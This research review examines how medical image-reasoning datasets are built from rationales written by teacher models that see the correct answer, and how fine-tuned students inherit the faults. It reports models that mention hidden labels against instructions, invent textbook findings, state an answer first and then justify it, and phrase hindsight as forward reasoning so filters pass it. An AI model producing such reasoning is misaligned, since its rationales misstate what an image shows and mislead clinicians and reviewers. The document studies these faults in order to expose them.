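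The instructions behind *MedAD-R1* are much more explicit about what the writer knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,422 images from 16 public datasets and turned the existing annotations into multiple-choice questions. A medical model, MedGemma-27B, first describes each image. If the image is abnormal, the model receives an outline of the abnormality, the type of scan, the body part and the location. Zhang and colleagues told the model that these annotations "are not themselves visual evidence", and that it should look at the image first and state clearly if the outlined area contains nothing distinguishable.

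Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image, the question, the options, the correct answer and the description. It must begin with observations, rely on the image if it conflicts with the description, and report when the evidence is insufficient or contradicts the answer. Of the five projects, this one most clearly allows the rationale to contradict the label, which is sensible because labels can be wrong.

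However, the later checks probably removed most of these objections. Five master's students with medical backgrounds checked whether each rationale was grounded in the image, relevant to the question, supportive of the answer, and free of invented findings and contradictions. They accepted 62.4% as written, corrected 8.4%, and sent the other 29.2% back until a new version passed. The answers stayed fixed, and all 130,146 questions ended up with an accepted rationale. A rationale containing the words "the image does not show this" would not support the answer, so the students would have had to correct it or send it back.

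The acceptance rate is also weak evidence about diagnosis, because about 59% of the questions are only about the type of scan or the body part shown, and just 1,022 are about the type of disease.

| Rationales | What the writer has that the student will not | Instruction about hiding it | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChain, by Dukre and colleagues | Correct box, at both writing stages | Do not mention the box; write as if the answer were unknown | Final box must match; quality threshold |
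| OpenMedReason, by Baghbanzadeh and colleagues | Correct answer, caption and text of the paper | Do not mention the answer, caption or article | GPT-5 rejects unsupported claims, weak justifications and irrelevant content |
| Fundus-R1, by Deng and colleagues | Correct answer and reference knowledge about it | None in the main paper | Qwen3-Max rejects missing or incorrect findings and mismatched knowledge |
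| MedAD-R1, by Zhang and colleagues | Correct answer, outline of the abnormality and facts about the scan | None; begin with observations and report conflicts | Human review against five criteria |
| Med-Agentic, by Zhou and colleagues | Diagnosis, its typical appearance and sometimes a box | Hide the diagnosis; write as forward deduction | Filters for telltale phrases and disease names; clinicians read a sample |

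### What an instruction to hide the answer can remove

Developers have reason to keep references to the supplied answer out of the rationales, because a student model trained on phrases such as "the given box" would also use them for new patients, whose images have no box.

Models told not to mention the reference material they were given sometimes mention it anyway. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model that was given a grading rubric for text-only medical questions and told to address the criteria "naturally without explicitly referencing them". But in the reasoning before its answer, the teacher went through the rubric item by item, often by number. The researchers searched 4,000 of these outputs for words such as "rubric" and "checklist" and found that this was the usual pattern. Matched outputs written without a rubric almost never contained such words. The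 published example comes from a small model with four billion parameters, and larger models may follow the instruction better. The researchers solved the problem by excluding the reasoning from training, but a rationale dataset can't do this because its purpose is to provide the reasoning.

Most developers therefore add a filter. Zhou and colleagues used software to reject any observation that contained one of 74 phrases, such as "within the box" or "as the label says". They also rejected the short label attached to an observation if it matched one of 317 disease names. The phrase filter caught about 4.1% of outputs overall and 0.9% by the end of development.

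Two clinicians then read a sample of 200 finished rationales. Three had hindsight phrasing that the filter had missed, and 11 were borderline. Zhou and colleagues removed the faulty ones together with those for neighboring images, 168 in total. At the same 1.5% rate, about 450 of the 29,992 rationales used in training would have had this fault. That estimate is very rough because it is based on three cases, but some faulty rationales probably stayed in.

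Another way to handle a failed check is to have the teacher try again. In *VITAL* (2026), the teacher receives the target's name and an extra copy of the medical image with the target marked. If a filter finds signs of the annotation in the text, the pipeline adds a stricter reminder and the teacher starts over. The teacher still has the same privileged information, including the marked image, so the second attempt differs mainly in how carefully it avoids mentioning that information.

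A model can also judge whether a rationale sounds like hindsight. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) gives a judge model the question about a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report, the correct answer and the rationale. It treats explicit signs that the writer saw the answer and explained backwards as a serious problem, along with strong conflict with the report. The rationale should also "read like reasoning based on image interpretation". The judge can check the findings against the report, but whether the text reads like image interpretation depends on its style, which a writer who knows the answer can imitate.

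Instructions can affect the order of a rationale as well as its wording. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate, the share of rationales that state the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. It was 47.4% when the model had the answer and ordinary instructions to explain it, 36.0% when they told it to derive the result first, and 26.6% when it did not have the answer. The instruction in *MedAD-R1* to begin with observations should delay the answer in a similar way, although the numbers may differ for images.

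### The choice of evidence

The confident pneumonia rationale at the start of the first section never mentions a label. It moves from a finding to an interpretation to the diagnosis, so it would pass every phrase filter described above. If the air bronchograms it describes are not in the image, the writer added them because the label was pneumonia, and the filters would not remove them.

The notation from STaR, in which a writer with the label draws a rationale from $p(r \mid x, y)$, makes the limit of a filter precise. Here $x$ includes the image as well as the question. Let $B$ be the set of rationales that contain a banned phrase. If the developer rejects these and asks again until one passes, the rationales that remain follow the distribution

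$$p(r \mid x, y, r \notin B) = \frac{p(r \mid x, y)}{1 - p(B \mid x, y)} \qquad \text{for } r \notin B.$$

The filter divides the probability of every rationale that passes by the same denominator, so the relative odds between any two of them don't change. Suppose a writer who knows the label is four times as likely to produce a clean-sounding rationale with air bronchograms as one without them. The ratio is still four to one after the filter, even if a writer without the label would have been equally likely to produce either. A check for unsupported findings can change these odds because it adds rationales with invented bronchograms to $B$. How much it helps depends on whether the checker can tell that the bronchograms aren't there.

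An instruction can do more than a filter because it changes what the model writes. But the label is still in the model's input. Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they already knew when he asked them to, and models may be better or worse at this than people.

Zhou and colleagues provide some direct evidence on the choice of observations. They generated the rationales for the same training images again, withholding the diagnosis and the description of its typical appearance from every step, and compared the kinds of observation in the two versions. The mean Jaccard similarity (the number of kinds in both versions divided by the number in either) was 0.76. For two rationales of equal length, about one observation in seven was therefore of a different kind.

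The difference is modest, and some of it may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. However, the similarity score compares only the kinds of observation in each version, so two versions that discuss a lesion's margin match on that point even if one calls it smooth and the other irregular. The typical appearance of the disease would be most likely to influence that choice of description.

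Hiding the answer also makes a dataset harder to audit. A stray "consistent with the given diagnosis" is a fault in a training example, but it lets anyone who checks the data see that the writer started from the label. Zhou and colleagues' two clinicians judged 186 of the 200 sampled rationales "faithful and forward-looking", meaning that the reasoning could plausibly have come before the diagnosis, although the diagnosis had come first for every rationale in the dataset. The clinicians were judging how the text read, so a rationale that shows no sign of the label will pass. Dukre and colleagues disclose in their paper that the diagnosis came first, but someone who has only the rationales would have to learn this from the dataset's documentation.

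## How does knowing the answer change what gets written?

A label rules out rationales that end in a different diagnosis, and it can also lead the writer to produce text nobody would have written from the image alone. Probability theory helps separate these two effects because it gives the exact result of the first.

### Selecting a rationale or composing one

Take a chest X-ray with a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, and the question of whether the patch is pneumonia or a collapsed part of the lung. The label is "pneumonia". As before, $x$ stands for the image and question, $y$ for the label and $r$ for a rationale. A model without the label draws its rationale from $p(r \mid x)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each rationale should have once the model learns the label:

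$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term in the numerator is the probability that the model would write this rationale without seeing the label. The second is the probability that the rationale leads to the label. The denominator is how often the model reaches the label at all, which is the same for every rationale. A rationale therefore becomes more likely if it leads to the label more often than the model's average, and less likely if it does so less often. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this formula to argue that text models should see the answer during training.

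Most rationales settle their own answer. One that ends "so this is a collapsed lung" never leads to "pneumonia", so $p(y \mid x, r)$ is zero, and for one that ends in "pneumonia" it is one. The formula then removes every rationale with a different ending and scales up the rest in proportion. A developer can get the same result without showing the model the label, by collecting many blind rationales and keeping those whose answer matches. Exact conditioning on the label is therefore equivalent to answer-blind writing followed by a correctness filter. (This also holds if a rationale leaves the answer open and the model picks one afterwards, because the filter then keeps that rationale as often as it leads to the label.)

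The table works this through for three candidate rationales. All the numbers are invented.

| Rationale | Stated findings that the image shows | Written without the label | Blind plus filter, or exact conditioning | Written by a model prompted with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs infection against collapse, settles on pneumonia | 100% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| Reads the patch as collapse | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
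| Cites air bronchograms that are not there, concludes pneumonia | 40% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Without the label, the model reaches "pneumonia" 40% of the time: 30% with the careful rationale and 10% with the third rationale, which invents air bronchograms. The filter raises these shares to 75% (0.30/0.40) and 25%, so there are three careful rationales for every faulty one both before and after filtering. The filtered set therefore contains some invented air bronchograms, but only those the model invented without seeing the label.

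When a developer puts the label in the prompt and asks the model to explain why it is right, the model writes the sort of text that usually explains such an answer instead of carrying out this calculation. In the last column, this reverses the ratio to three faulty rationales for every careful one. Filtering for correct answers can't separate the last two columns, since every rationale in both ends in "pneumonia".

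Lee and colleagues measured answer-first rates in mathematics, and their results show that the two distributions differ in practice. They kept only correct rationales, so exact conditioning would have produced the same rate whether or not the model was given the answer. The rates differed, and they also changed with the wording of the instruction. Bayes' rule has no term for the wording of a prompt, so part of the difference must come from what the developer asks for.

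Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat a model that has an answer hint as an approximation to the exact distribution, and train it to come closer. If $q$ is the distribution that the hinted model actually uses, the remaining error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_r q(r) \log \frac{q(r)}{p(r \mid x, y)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the invented numbers it is 0.55. To reduce it, they train the hinted model on rationales written without the hint, weighted by how often each leads to a correct answer. The medical projects described in the previous section relied on prompts and later checks instead.

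Lin and colleagues also prove that conditioning on the answer raises the average usefulness of the rationales. They define the usefulness $s$ of a rationale as the probability that it leads to the reference answer. If the blind average is $\mu$, the average after conditioning is

$$\mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu},$$

which can't be lower. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24, so the average rises to 1. But by this definition the rationale with imaginary air bronchograms is exactly as useful as the careful one.

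*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the proof to other measures of quality, as long as quality does not tend to fall as the chance of reaching the right answer rises. That condition can fail for images. If quality is the share of stated findings that the image shows, the blind rationales in the table average 88%, and the prompted model averages 55%. Exact conditioning lowers the blind average to 85% because it removes mostly accurate descriptions that ended in "collapse".

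Both proofs concern exact conditioning, so they don't establish that a prompted model improves when shown the answer. Showing the answer is still useful in practice because it produces rationales for hard questions. Lin and colleagues gave a small text model the answers to 50 questions it had failed eight times each. For more than half, a judge model found the resulting reasoning coherent and free of signs that the writer knew the answer. A text judge can follow an argument, but a coherent rationale about an image may still describe something the image doesn't show.

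### Six faults in the text

The most obvious fault is a rationale that openly refers to the label. For an ultrasound scan, it might say, "The bright spot with a shadow behind it matches the provided diagnosis of gallstones", or state that the ground truth is gallstones. The medical reasoning may be sound, but a reader can tell that the writer had information from outside the image.

The second fault is giving the answer before the evidence, as in "This is a melanoma. The border is irregular and there are several colors." The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so once a student model has written "melanoma", nothing it then writes about the border can influence that choice. The order is not a medical error, since a dermatologist might also recognize a melanoma at a glance and list the features afterwards. Together, these two faults make up answer leakage.

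The third fault is describing a textbook finding that the image does not show. For example, a retinal photograph with only a few small hemorrhages is labeled "moderate diabetic retinopathy", but the rationale describes "multiple microaneurysms, hemorrhages and cotton-wool spots". These are all typical of the disease, so a reader who checks the rationale against a textbook will not notice the error.

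A finding can also be unsupported because a particular image doesn't show enough to confirm it. In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from pairs of scans of the same patient, one with contrast dye and one without. Each pair shares one question, one answer and one short statement of the evidence. One question asks whether a liver has one tumor or several. A model correctly answered "multiple" from the scan with dye but answered "solitary" from the plain scan. The shared statement has to support "multiple" for both. Zhao and colleagues told the writing model not to claim that lesions are equally visible in both scans, but a student model trained on the plain scan may still learn to state a number of tumors that the scan doesn't show.

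Models also invent findings when they aren't given a label. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a model that tended to explain basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in generic terms that did not come from the image. When the researchers covered the main lesion in 200 photographs, the model should have declined to diagnose, but it gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that several models, shown a blank image with a question about a heart attack, described electrocardiogram findings that matched one of the answer options. These models apparently chose an answer and then described evidence for it, and a label in the prompt gives them the answer to start from.

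The fourth fault is leaving out counter-evidence and alternatives. A rationale for a child's wrist X-ray labeled "fracture" might read, "A dark line crosses the end of the radius, which indicates a fracture." It doesn't mention that a child's growth plate also looks like a dark line near the end of the bone, or explain why this line is not a growth plate. Someone who checks each stated finding against the image would still pass the rationale, because the line is there.

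For text-only reasoning, *Efficient LLM Reasoning* presents this kind of omission as an advantage, because people who explain a known answer leave out their failed attempts and so write a shorter explanation. A failed attempt at an equation may be worthless once someone has found the solution. But the alternatives that a radiologist rejected help justify the diagnosis, and they become more important when a later image looks slightly different.

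The fifth fault is that the rationale leaves out uncertainty. For example, a CT scan shows a small lung nodule that a biopsy later finds to be cancer, and the rationale reads, "The nodule is malignant." The biopsy justifies that confidence, but the image, which is all a student model will have, may not.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution affects expressions of doubt in mathematical reasoning. They gave a reasoning model 100 problems that it usually failed and counted ten words that tend to signal doubt or a second look, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used 182.5 of these words per response without help and 8.8 with a full worked solution in the prompt. Responses written with the solution were also much shorter, but the rate of these words still fell, from about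 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

A diagnostic label contains much less information than a worked solution. Kim and colleagues also tested giving the model only the solution's brief final write-up, without the long reasoning. The model then used 159.8 of these words, only 12% fewer than without help, although its score rose from 0.30 to 0.78. A single word such as "pneumonia" might therefore remove less doubt than the headline figure suggests. Captions, lesion outlines and descriptions of typical appearance give the writer more information and could remove more doubt. Instructions to avoid hedging, such as those OpenMedReason gave its editing model, could also remove more.

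The last fault is internal contradiction, in which an honest description is followed by an imposed conclusion: "The lungs are clear, with no consolidation. These findings indicate pneumonia." Deng and colleagues give a real example from a model that received a retinal scan and its label, exudative macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels leak fluid under or into the retina. The model reported no clear signs of active leakage, although fluid was visible, and still concluded that the disease was exudative.

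Trained models make similar mistakes without seeing the label. *HERO* (2026) describes one chest X-ray model that wrote "without focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" in its reasoning and then reported pneumonia. Another wrote that there was no fluid around the lung and no air trapped outside it, then reported both.

A reader who notices a contradiction at least knows that something is wrong. The writer can remove it by admitting that the image does not support the label, or by changing the description to fit the label. If the developer has fixed the answer and rejects any rationale that doesn't support it, the writer can only change the description. Checking only for contradictions may therefore lead writers to replace them with unsupported findings, which are harder to notice.

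### Evidence chosen with the whole case in view

The choice of evidence can make a diagnosis look easier than it was, even if every statement is true. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured this with 181 written medical cases, each split into separate facts such as a symptom or test result. In one condition, a language model saw only how the patient first presented and asked for one piece of information at a time. In the other, it saw all the facts, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the patient from the first few facts each method supplied.

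The model that had to request facts reached the correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases after three requests. With the top three facts chosen in hindsight, accuracy was 73.5%. Part of the difference arose because the requesting model received fewer facts. Many requests repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number of facts in each case, accuracy was still 63.0%.

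The two methods also chose different facts. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact it ranked first in hindsight. Ling also tried giving the model a menu of the available kinds of information, with the results hidden. In the 120 cases used for this test, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% whether the model used the menu or asked free questions.

The order of the hindsight facts also affected accuracy. In a test on 100 cases, accuracy over the first six steps averaged 70.3% when the facts came in their chosen order and 44.3% when Ling reversed it. A rationale that opens with the most telling finding therefore does not show how long a reader without hindsight might take to reach that finding.

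The comparison favors hindsight in two ways. The model that ranked the facts had already read every test result, while the model that asked had to guess which tests would be informative. Ling also included only cases that the model could solve with full information. Ling acknowledges that some of the gap is unavoidable. But the hindsight model did not know the diagnosis, so a writer who has the label knows more and may select evidence even more narrowly.

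These were text cases, whereas a single X-ray shows all its evidence at once, so nobody has to request it. The closest parallel in imaging is deciding where to look. A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, most of which may show nothing unusual. The doctors who annotated brain scans for Le-Duc and colleagues picked slices that highlighted the changes most relevant to Alzheimer's disease. If they knew each patient's dementia grade when they chose, hindsight shaped the evidence before the writing began. Whether or not they knew, the rationale starts from a slice that has already been selected, so it cannot teach a model how to find one.

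### When the label is wrong

Suppose that the patient with the hazy patch really had a collapsed lung and the label "pneumonia" is a mistake. A model that receives this label might write this (invented) rationale:

> The right lower zone is dense and contains air bronchograms. The lung volume is normal, which makes collapse less likely. The appearance is typical of bacterial pneumonia.

The rationale mentions the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, but rejects it on the grounds that the lung volume is normal, which the image does not show. Normal volume would otherwise be a good argument, because a collapsed lung takes up less space. A student model trained on this example learns both a wrong answer and a false description of the image.

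Blind writing gives some protection against this. In the invented table, 60% of the blind rationales concluded that the lung had collapsed, and a developer who saw so many disagreements could have the label checked. A filter that only tests whether rationales match the label would keep the other 40%, which support the wrong label. When the image contradicts the label more clearly, few blind rationales match it, and the image may drop out of the dataset. A model prompted with the label will usually write a rationale for it even then.

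Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a blind model reaches the label 70% of the time when the label is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. With one attempt per image, the filter keeps 665 rationales for correct labels and 5 for wrong ones, so wrong labels fall from 5% of the dataset to 0.7%. A model that is given the label and always complies produces 1,000 rationales, 50 of which support wrong labels. The blind method also loses 285 correctly labeled images, probably the harder ones. It would filter out fewer wrong labels if the model's errors tended to match those in the labels, which could easily happen if, for example, collapse is mistaken for pneumonia in both.

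A persuasive rationale may also make the error harder for a reviewer to catch. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could spot false statements about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of them without a rationale and 70% with one written by a clinician. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96% to 74%. Only about half of the statements these models flagged were false, so they were poor judges to begin with. The rationale mainly made them more willing to accept statements, whether true or false.

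Rationales written by a language model had no consistent effect on how many false statements models caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more with a rationale (96%) than without one, while Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, dropped from 84% to 24% when given one. A fluent defense of a wrong label can therefore mislead some automatic reviewers, but not all.

### How often reviewers find these faults

The largest count comes from the retinal images of Deng and colleagues. Their pipeline wrote 146,425 rationales and kept 80,115, so the automatic check rejected 45.3%. It looked for several faults:

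- a description that does not fit the type of image
- a missing finding that the reference texts treat as essential for the diagnosis
- a redundant or incorrect finding
- medical knowledge that is missing or does not match the label

This figure shows that a pipeline given the right answers can still produce many rationales that fail its own check, but it doesn't measure how often hindsight-written rationales are wrong in general. Qwen3-Max both wrote and checked the rationales. It worked from text, so it could compare a rationale with the list of findings but not with the photograph. If the list included a lesion that wasn't there, the rationale could repeat it and pass. Qwen3-Max may also have rejected sound rationales. In a related task, it agreed with human judgments on 158 of 200 pieces of reasoning. Deng and colleagues don't break down the rejections by fault, so we can't tell how many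 were for invented findings and how many for missing ones.

Deng and colleagues also had six ophthalmologists look at 110 retinal photographs and compare two rationales for each, in random order. A general model had written one freely from the image, question and answer, and the two-model pipeline had produced the other. The rate of invented lesions was 54.8% for the free-form rationales and 24.1% for the pipeline's.

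The experts' other scores help explain the first figure. On a five-point scale, the free-form rationales averaged 3.7 for clinical correctness but only 1.8 for faithfulness to the image. They gave reasonable accounts of the disease but did not describe the photograph well, as one would expect from a writer relying on textbook knowledge. The pipeline scored 4.4 and 3.9 on the same measures.

In a separate test, Deng and colleagues extracted the findings from free-form rationales for retinal photographs and compared them with the known lesions in each photograph. When a photograph had no microaneurysms, the earliest classic sign of diabetic eye disease, the rationales still reported them about 77% of the time. Across six kinds of sign, they mentioned an average of only 43% of those present. Some omissions may be deliberate, since a short explanation need not list everything, but they still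 leave the reader with an incomplete account of what the photograph shows.

Before generating the full dataset, Zhao and colleagues asked a radiologist to review 900 short evidence statements about liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the statements from the question, the correct answer and facts taken from lesion outlines. The radiologist gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for factual accuracy and support for the answer. The main problem was that the model described lesion characteristics that the supplied information did not establish. Zhao and colleagues then prohibited unsupported findings and told the model to stay general when it was unsure of a detail. The same radiologist gave a 20% sample of the final dataset an average of 4.5. An average score doesn't show how many statements contained an invented finding, but the problem is the same kind the ophthalmologists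 found.

By contrast, the expert who reviewed 2,000 rationales for Dukre and colleagues accepted 98.25% of them. The other 35 had minor to moderate reasoning errors, although every box was correct. The expert judged whether each rationale was clinically plausible, consistent with the images and task, and directed at the right target. A writer who already has the correct box should do well on plausibility and target. Deng and colleagues asked specifically about invented lesions, and a specialist can look for each one in a retinal photograph. The difference in what reviewers were asked probably explains much of the gap between the two results. Dukre and colleagues warn that a review by one person is not validation by several specialists.

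None of these reviews had the same model write about the same images with and without the label, so they don't show how many of the faults come from knowing it. The ophthalmologists' review does allow a rough comparison, because they also examined the output of a small model that Deng and colleagues had trained without rationales and that wrote about test images without seeing the label. Its rate of invented lesions was 49.4%, close to the 54.8% for free-form rationales written with the label. The models differed in size and training and wrote about different photographs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the label. But the similar rates suggest that a large share of invented lesions comes from models reading images poorly, and that hiding the label would not remove them.

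## What happens to a model trained on these rationales?

Fine-tuning teaches a student model to reproduce its examples, including their faults, but those faults need not lower its accuracy. A student can learn to describe findings that aren't in the image and still name the right disease. To find out what harm hindsight does, a researcher has to train two students on rationales that differ only in whether the writer had the answer. Lee and colleagues did this for mathematics, where a computer can check every final answer.

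### Two students, one difference

Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem twice given only the problem. They also prompted it twice with the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. From each pair, they kept the first attempt that ended in the correct answer, and they used only problems where both pairs had one. This gave them two training sets covering the same 935 problems. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings, then tested both copies on new problems without giving them the answers.

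| Test | Student of answer-blind rationales | Student of hindsight-written rationales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
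| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on answer-blind rationales left its score almost unchanged, while training on hindsight-written ones lowered it substantially. Filtering out wrong answers would not have caught the problem, because every rationale in both sets ended in the right answer. Both trained models scored 95.3% on the easiest problems, but the hindsight-trained model did worse as difficulty increased and was 20.1 points behind on the two hardest levels. These figures are averages over three training runs.

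The hindsight-written rationales were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind ones, so the student might have scored lower because it learned to produce shorter reasoning. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its hindsight-written counterpart and trained another student on the shortened texts. It scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the lower score.

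The design leaves out every problem the model failed without help, and developers most want to use hints on those problems. Lee and colleagues therefore also followed the STaR recipe, which gives the model the answer only after it has failed. Hindsight-written rationales then made up 45.8% of the training set. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% for a student trained only on the answer-blind rationales, so the extra problems did not make up for the way the model had explained them.

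### Guessing first and arguing afterwards

The hindsight-written rationales gave the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning more often than the answer-blind ones. The two students showed the same difference on new problems, where they were not given the answer. The hindsight student stated its eventual answer early in 48.7% of its responses and the answer-blind student in 36.5%, close to the original model's 38.7%. The gap between the students remained on the 387 problems that all three models solved (45.2% versus 35.8%), so it does not come only from problems the hindsight student got wrong.

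Part of the gap comes from length. The hindsight student's responses were about 29% longer, so the first fifth of each response was longer too. When Lee and colleagues counted answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points, so the habit did transfer, but less strongly than it appears from the main figures.

The way fine-tuning works helps explain this habit. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the share of training examples like $x$ that carry the label $y$, and let $q(r \mid x, y)$ be the distribution from which a writer with the label draws a rationale. The student never receives the label as an input, so from its side the rationales for $x$ follow a mixture:

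$$p_{\text{train}}(r \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, q(r \mid x, y)$$

Fine-tuning moves the student toward this mixture. A student that matched it perfectly would behave as if it first picked a label at random, weighted by how often each label occurs with such inputs, and then wrote a hindsight rationale for it.

A mathematics problem has only one correct answer, so a perfect student would state it as early as the teacher did. A real student can do this only if it can solve the problem before writing any working. Otherwise it has to guess, and may then write a justification for the guess. Lee and colleagues' figures fit this account. The hindsight student stated its answer early in 74.2% of the 62 wrong responses they could score, compared with 44.7% of the correct ones.

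Suppose that 70% of X-rays with a certain hazy patch are labeled "pneumonia" and 30% "collapsed lung", and that the teacher always writes a confident rationale for the label it receives. The perfect student would argue confidently for pneumonia 70% of the time and for collapsed lung 30% of the time. It would almost never write a rationale that weighs the two. A developer could recover the 70–30 split by sampling many responses, but a clinician who reads only one would see no sign of uncertainty.

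Lee and colleagues also tested whether the rationales with early answers caused most of the drop in students' scores. They divided the 935 hindsight-written rationales into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. In one run, the first student scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. To check whether the problems in the first group were poor training material, they also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Early answers therefore account for most of the loss, and Lee and colleagues found further support for this when they changed the instructions or cut out the line with the early answer. But even without early answers, the student trained on hindsight-written rationales scored 8.6 points lower than the one trained on answer-blind rationales for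 the same problems.

The hindsight student also failed to produce an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Its responses were longer than the other student's, even though its training examples were shorter. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned to work toward an unknown answer, so it kept writing without settling on one. On problems that both students finished, the hindsight student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

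The loss also occurs in models other than Qwen3-8B. Across eight models, each trained on its own rationales, it ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger in models that, when shown the answer, moved it further toward the start of the rationale, a tendency developers can measure before training. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when trained on rationales from two unrelated teachers. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and every training example passed its tests, the loss was about nine points.

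### Why multiple-choice tests showed no loss

On the two multiple-choice tests in the table, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that hindsight harms a student model only when it must derive the answer rather than select one from a list.

Their test supports a narrower conclusion because they trained both students on mathematics and then gave them multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The results show that bad habits learned from mathematics did not hurt performance on those questions. The test did not cover a student trained on rationales that explain known answers to multiple-choice questions. Developers of medical models usually train on such rationales, using the same type of question that the model will later answer.

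The claim that the tests need little derivation is also debatable. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, some of which require calculation. It has only 198 questions, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The MMLU result is more reliable because it is based on 2,000 questions.

Still, the difference between selecting an answer and deriving one matters for medical images, because many questions in medical datasets are multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Training on hindsight-written rationales might do little harm to accuracy if answering these questions is mostly selection, but it could cause losses like those seen in mathematics if answering them is closer to derivation.

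### Is reading an image derivation or selection?

Some image questions only require selecting an answer. Most questions in the dataset by Zhang and colleagues ask only about the type of scan or the body part, which a model can recognize without intermediate steps. Diagnosis can work this way too. The radiologists studied by Norman and colleagues seemed to start from an overall impression.

Other questions look more like derivation. To say whether a tumor has grown, a reader has to find it on two scans, measure it on both and compare the results, and a mistake at any step can change the answer. *Step-CoT* (2026) breaks image reading into a chain of seven questions, including whether something abnormal is present, how it is distributed, where it is and what secondary effects it has. In a comparison on 200 cases, the project's larger model beat clinicians at detection (88.5% against 72.1%) but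 did worse at judging secondary effects (75.2% against 91.0%), so doing well at one step doesn't guarantee doing well at another. But being able to divide a reading into steps doesn't show that a model needs to write the early steps to get the later ones right.

The format of a test can reduce even a complicated image reading to choosing an answer. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues gave five models the questions from their medical test but replaced each image with a blank one. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, so the models could still pick many answers from clues in the text. Their scores for the quality of the written reasoning fell further, by 30% to 51%. Without the images, the models could still recall medical facts but could not connect them to the patient.

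*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Across four sets of medical image questions, one model trained with images by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) scored best when it received no image. The sample was small, at 100 questions per set, but a multiple-choice score can clearly stay high when a model makes little use of the image. It might therefore also stay high if hindsight-written rationales had damaged the model's descriptions.

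A reader of an image first has to see what is there, and neither "derivation" nor "selection" covers that step. A mathematics problem gives all its facts in words, so its rationale only has to reason from them, but a rationale about an X-ray has to supply the facts first. If those facts wrongly include fluid around a lung, later reasoning cannot correct the error.

This suggests that the loss of accuracy found in mathematics is most likely to carry over to image tasks that require measurement, comparison or a search through many slices, and may be small for questions that a model can answer from a general impression. With images, a student model can also learn to invent findings while its answers remain correct, which is a kind of harm that mathematics cannot show.

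### Students that cite a ground truth they never saw

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) examined answer leakage in a medical setting in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*. They used written patient histories from published case reports, and no images. They gave the teacher, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each history with its confirmed diagnosis and told it to save any explicit use of the diagnosis for the end. The teacher wrote rationales for 18,388 cases. A student with 1.5 billion parameters then learned to produce the rationale and diagnosis from the history alone.

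The teacher often wrote that the "ground truth is" a certain disease. In one example, an 18-year-old had mild weakness of the face and palate, legs that tired when swimming, and a slightly raised muscle enzyme level. The teacher called these classic signs of nemaline myopathy, an inherited muscle disease, and added, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The teacher could safely write this because the diagnosis was in its prompt.

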